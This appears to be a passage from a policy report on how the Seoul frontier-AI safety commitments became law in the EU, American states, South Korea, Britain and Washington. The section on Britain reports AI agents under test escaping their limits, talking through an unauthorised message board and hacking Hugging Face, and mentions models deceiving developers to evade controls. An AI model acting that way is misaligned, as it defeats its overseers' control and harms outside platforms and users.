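Mistral's signature matters most, because the company had published no framework for Seoul. If one of its models is above the EU threshold, which is likely, Mistral must now give the AI Office a framework. The public may never see it in full, because the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes European disclosures as private and Californian ones as less detailed but public.

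The European duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, examine a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. No summit or outside grader had such powers. The Commission's AI Office could use them to check both whether a framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. The powers are two months old, so it is too early to tell how the AI Office will use them.

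### California

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The requirement to comply turns a company's own promises into legal duties. A developer that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the Attorney General can sue for it.

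The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased model weights, outside assessments, internal governance and the risks of models that only the company's staff use. The company must review the framework every year. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

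The law also settles some questions that the Seoul text left open. A large developer must publish a report on each new model before or when it deploys the model. The report must include the results of the developer's risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines deployment as making a model available to others, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Under these rules, Google would have found it much harder to defend releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

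Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects staff who work on these risks if they report violations, so the Attorney General may get information from inside the companies.

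Suppose Fernhill, the hypothetical company with the twelve-page framework, is large enough for the law to cover it. In its next model card, Fernhill would have to summarise its tests and their results, rather than merely report that the model was below the biological threshold. If Fernhill had promised to test before release but tested two days afterwards, the Attorney General could sue. But someone would first have to tell the Attorney General about the late tests, because nobody from the state routinely examines the logs.

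Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law lacks a "systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also objects that the law sets no minimum standard. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and it could drop a promise by publishing a new policy. Governor Gavin Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough".

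The second objection is more serious for anyone hoping the law would preserve what companies promised at Seoul. A company whose framework says it "may" pause faces little legal risk if it doesn't. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause would probably have met the legal test for changing a framework, since the company published the new policy and its reasons together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

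An earlier version of the bill was stronger. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. For the smallest company subject to the bill's full requirements, the maximum penalty for one violation fell from 10% of annual revenue to 0.2%. Anthropic supported the bill, while business groups including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

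### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The original version required outside evaluations and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, which would have given the state its own standard for judging companies. But the final law is close to California's. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar apart from Illinois's audits. New York's law sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours, but does not protect whistleblowers.

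Illinois modeled its law on California's, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and added the independent audit requirement that California had removed. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the company complies with the law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

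The law also requires companies to comply with their own frameworks, so this audit should actually check whether they do. It resembles the private reviews that Homewood and colleagues proposed in 2025, except that a large developer cannot decline it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. These rules address some weaknesses of voluntary reviews, though the company will still choose and pay its auditor.

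The Attorney General enforces the Illinois law, and private citizens cannot sue under it. Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty as $3 million per violation. That figure needs some caution because the article is a news aggregator's account written before the governor signed the bill.

The first Illinois audits will begin almost three years after the Paris deadline, if the law is still in force. The Trump administration wants a light federal law that would override state rules on AI. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge such rules in court, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A federal law could still keep the main parts of the state laws, which CSIS recommends using as a blueprint.

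### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, developers of the most powerful models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for managing safety incidents. They report the results to the science ministry. These duties resemble paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, but the Act does not require a public framework or thresholds.

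The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. The fine of up to 30 million won is for ignoring such an order, not directly for poor risk management, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The sum is trivial for a company that spends billions on data centres, which would probably worry more about the order itself.

### The Seoul promises in law

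Most of the eight paragraphs in the Seoul commitments now have a legal counterpart somewhere. The table uses California's law to represent all three American states because their laws are very similar.

| Seoul paragraph | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Evaluate models and assess severe risks | Describe and carry out risk assessments, including for internal use | Identify and assess risks throughout the model's life |
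| II. Set thresholds | Define measurable levels of risk | Describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds | None |
| III. Describe safeguards | Reduce risks and secure the model | Describe and apply safeguards, including security for weights | Reduce risks |
| IV. Stop if risks stay above the thresholds | Under the Code, proceed only if the company judges the risks acceptable | None, unless the company's own framework promises it | None |
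| V. Keep improving | Update the framework | Review the framework yearly and explain its use of standards and best practice | None |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Under the Code, assign responsibility and resources | Describe internal governance | Maintain a risk management system |
| VII. Tell the public | Report to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed | Publish the framework and a report on each model | None for the framework; report to the ministry |
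| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions | State how far outside evaluators took part | None |

Legislators have done the least to write Paragraph IV, the promise to stop, into law. According to CSIS, California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The provision was among the most controversial in the bill, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined contains it. American legislators have made many of the related procedures compulsory, but they haven't required companies to include the promise to stop in their frameworks. The European Code comes closer, but it leaves companies to judge first whether a risk is acceptable.

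US law has strengthened Paragraph VII the most. Companies may still withhold trade secrets and information that could endanger security. But California's law adds two requirements that are not in the Seoul text. Companies must describe what they have removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

### Signatories outside every law

Nine of the twenty signatories probably have no legal duties on severe risks in any of the five places. The groups below are estimates, because there is no official list of covered companies and most developers do not disclose how much computing power they use.

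| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Probably covered in both the EU and the American states | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| Signed the EU Code, but coverage in the American states is doubtful or unlikely | Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI |
| Unclear | NVIDIA |
| Probably outside all five laws | G42, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, 01.AI |

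The Code's strictest duties apply only to companies whose models are powerful enough. Cohere and IBM have signed the Code but may not have such a model, in which case signing commits them to little on severe risks for now.

CSIS takes a narrower view of which companies the American laws cover. It cites estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That count probably understates the reach of California's law, which also counts the computing power used for later training and covers companies that have only begun to train such a model. Crowell & Moring take a much broader view, that the state laws cover "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world".

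Magic and Inflection AI are too small for California's full duties unless their revenue has grown enormously. If either trained a model above the state's threshold, it would only have to publish a basic report, with details such as the release date and intended uses. Naver and Samsung are large companies, but their models are probably below the South Korean threshold. Zhipu is the least certain case in the last group because its recent models are competitive. One of them could cross the European threshold, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it for the same duties.

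Five of the six signatories that never published a framework are in the last group, and the exception is Mistral. The laws have therefore mostly made publication compulsory for companies that had already published. This is partly deliberate, since legislators wanted to spare smaller developers, and a company with weak models poses less danger. But it means the laws will not complete the publication check that the summits left unfinished.

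New York may at least make the developers covered by its law easier to identify. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register with the state from November.

### Britain still relies on promises

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026, just after he returned from the New Delhi summit, that existing laws on subjects such as privacy and equality also apply to AI (transcript in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Regulators mostly enforce these laws after a system comes out, while the AI Security Institute examines models before release.

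The institute has no legal power to require this. Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a system if they found significant risks early. Narayan cited only the conditions on automated decision-making in a 2025 data law, and did not dispute Chakrabarti's point that AI, unlike medicines, needs no prior approval.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee and attended as a guest, asked whether the government planned to give the institute a basis in law. Narayan had seen "no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform", because the institute already had unparalleled access to unreleased models. His argument is fair while companies cooperate, and a legal right to test might make them less open. But the institute's access depends on what each company decides, and Google gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model to the public.

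Narayan also called the discussion at Bletchley "a very insular, elite conversation" about very long-term risks, and welcomed the attention in New Delhi to harms people experience now, such as violence against women and girls. He said Britain had still helped present the International AI Safety Report there. His comments suggest that by 2026 the government considered the kind of risk covered by the Seoul commitments less urgent than it had two years earlier.

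That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their limits, communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The incident brought the question of legal requirements back to Parliament, and on 4 September Onwurah wrote to Narayan, who now attended Cabinet. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asks what developers must report after such an incident and whether the government trusts their tests. It also asks whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" or whether ministers are considering new legal requirements.

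Onwurah asked for an answer by 18 September and intended to publish it. It is unclear whether Narayan replied. Onwurah's question is more useful than the ones MPs asked about Google in 2025, because the government could not answer it by saying that it expects companies to keep their agreements.

A law like California's might not have required OpenAI to report the July attack. Under SB 53, theft of model weights or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack meets those conditions. A British law would need a broader definition to cover similar incidents reliably.

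On 14 September, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its inquiry was about human rights, so the proposal covers far more than severe risks from frontier models. A bill could require developers to publish a safety framework, but a government could also accept much of the committee's argument and leave the Seoul commitments voluntary. A week earlier, the government's update on AI had listed no bill on frontier models.

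### Washington's voluntary alternative

The US federal government has also preferred voluntary arrangements but has moved closer to examining models itself. CSIS dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June only let companies volunteer early access to the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, now has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, all of which signed the Seoul commitments.

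On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six Seoul signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force.

The outside auditor is a clear improvement on the Seoul text, which names no reviewer. The accord could also bring audits to some companies before Illinois requires them. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditor is allowed to examine and whether the public sees the findings.

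None of the nine Seoul signatories from outside the United States signed the accord, nor did Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic or Microsoft. The six that did sign include most of the leading American developers, but the accord cannot replace an international check.

### Where the laws came from

The American laws and the European Code probably developed alongside the Seoul commitments, from the same company practices and the same group of experts. There is little evidence that governments legislated because the summits had not checked the commitments.

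The EU's basic duties cannot have come from the Seoul commitments, because negotiators had agreed on the AI Act months earlier. Member states gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies made their commitments. The Code came later and could borrow from the companies' frameworks, several of which they had finished for the Paris deadline. Oxford researchers cited by CSIS compared the Code's safety measures with industry frameworks and found much agreement.

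California's records are more explicit. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". The analysis does not list the Seoul commitments as an influence. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, had introduced SB 1047 three months before the Seoul summit. The report came from experts whom Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047.

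But the companies' voluntary frameworks clearly mattered. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature says the major developers had already made publishing them "an industry best practice". It adds that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public, so reporting must be mandatory and standardised. Wiener's office says the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of corporate promises into something the public can enforce.

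None of this is specific to Seoul, and the first voluntary promises and frameworks predate the summit. Seoul probably contributed by increasing the number of published frameworks. When California legislated, it could treat such documents as normal practice, which made requiring developers to publish them less controversial than the shutdown rule in SB 1047.

CSIS attributes the similarity between the laws to "coevolution". The same few companies commented on all of them, and some experts worked on several. Bengio supported SB 1047 before helping to write the European Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California report and was a vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups. American state legislators also coordinated with one another. They took their threshold of 10²⁶ calculations from President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued seven months before Seoul.

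The legislature's complaint about inconsistent reporting is the best evidence that weak checking played some part, because it shows that voluntary publication had not satisfied legislators. But in its findings the legislature does not mention the summits or blame any government for failing to review the commitments.
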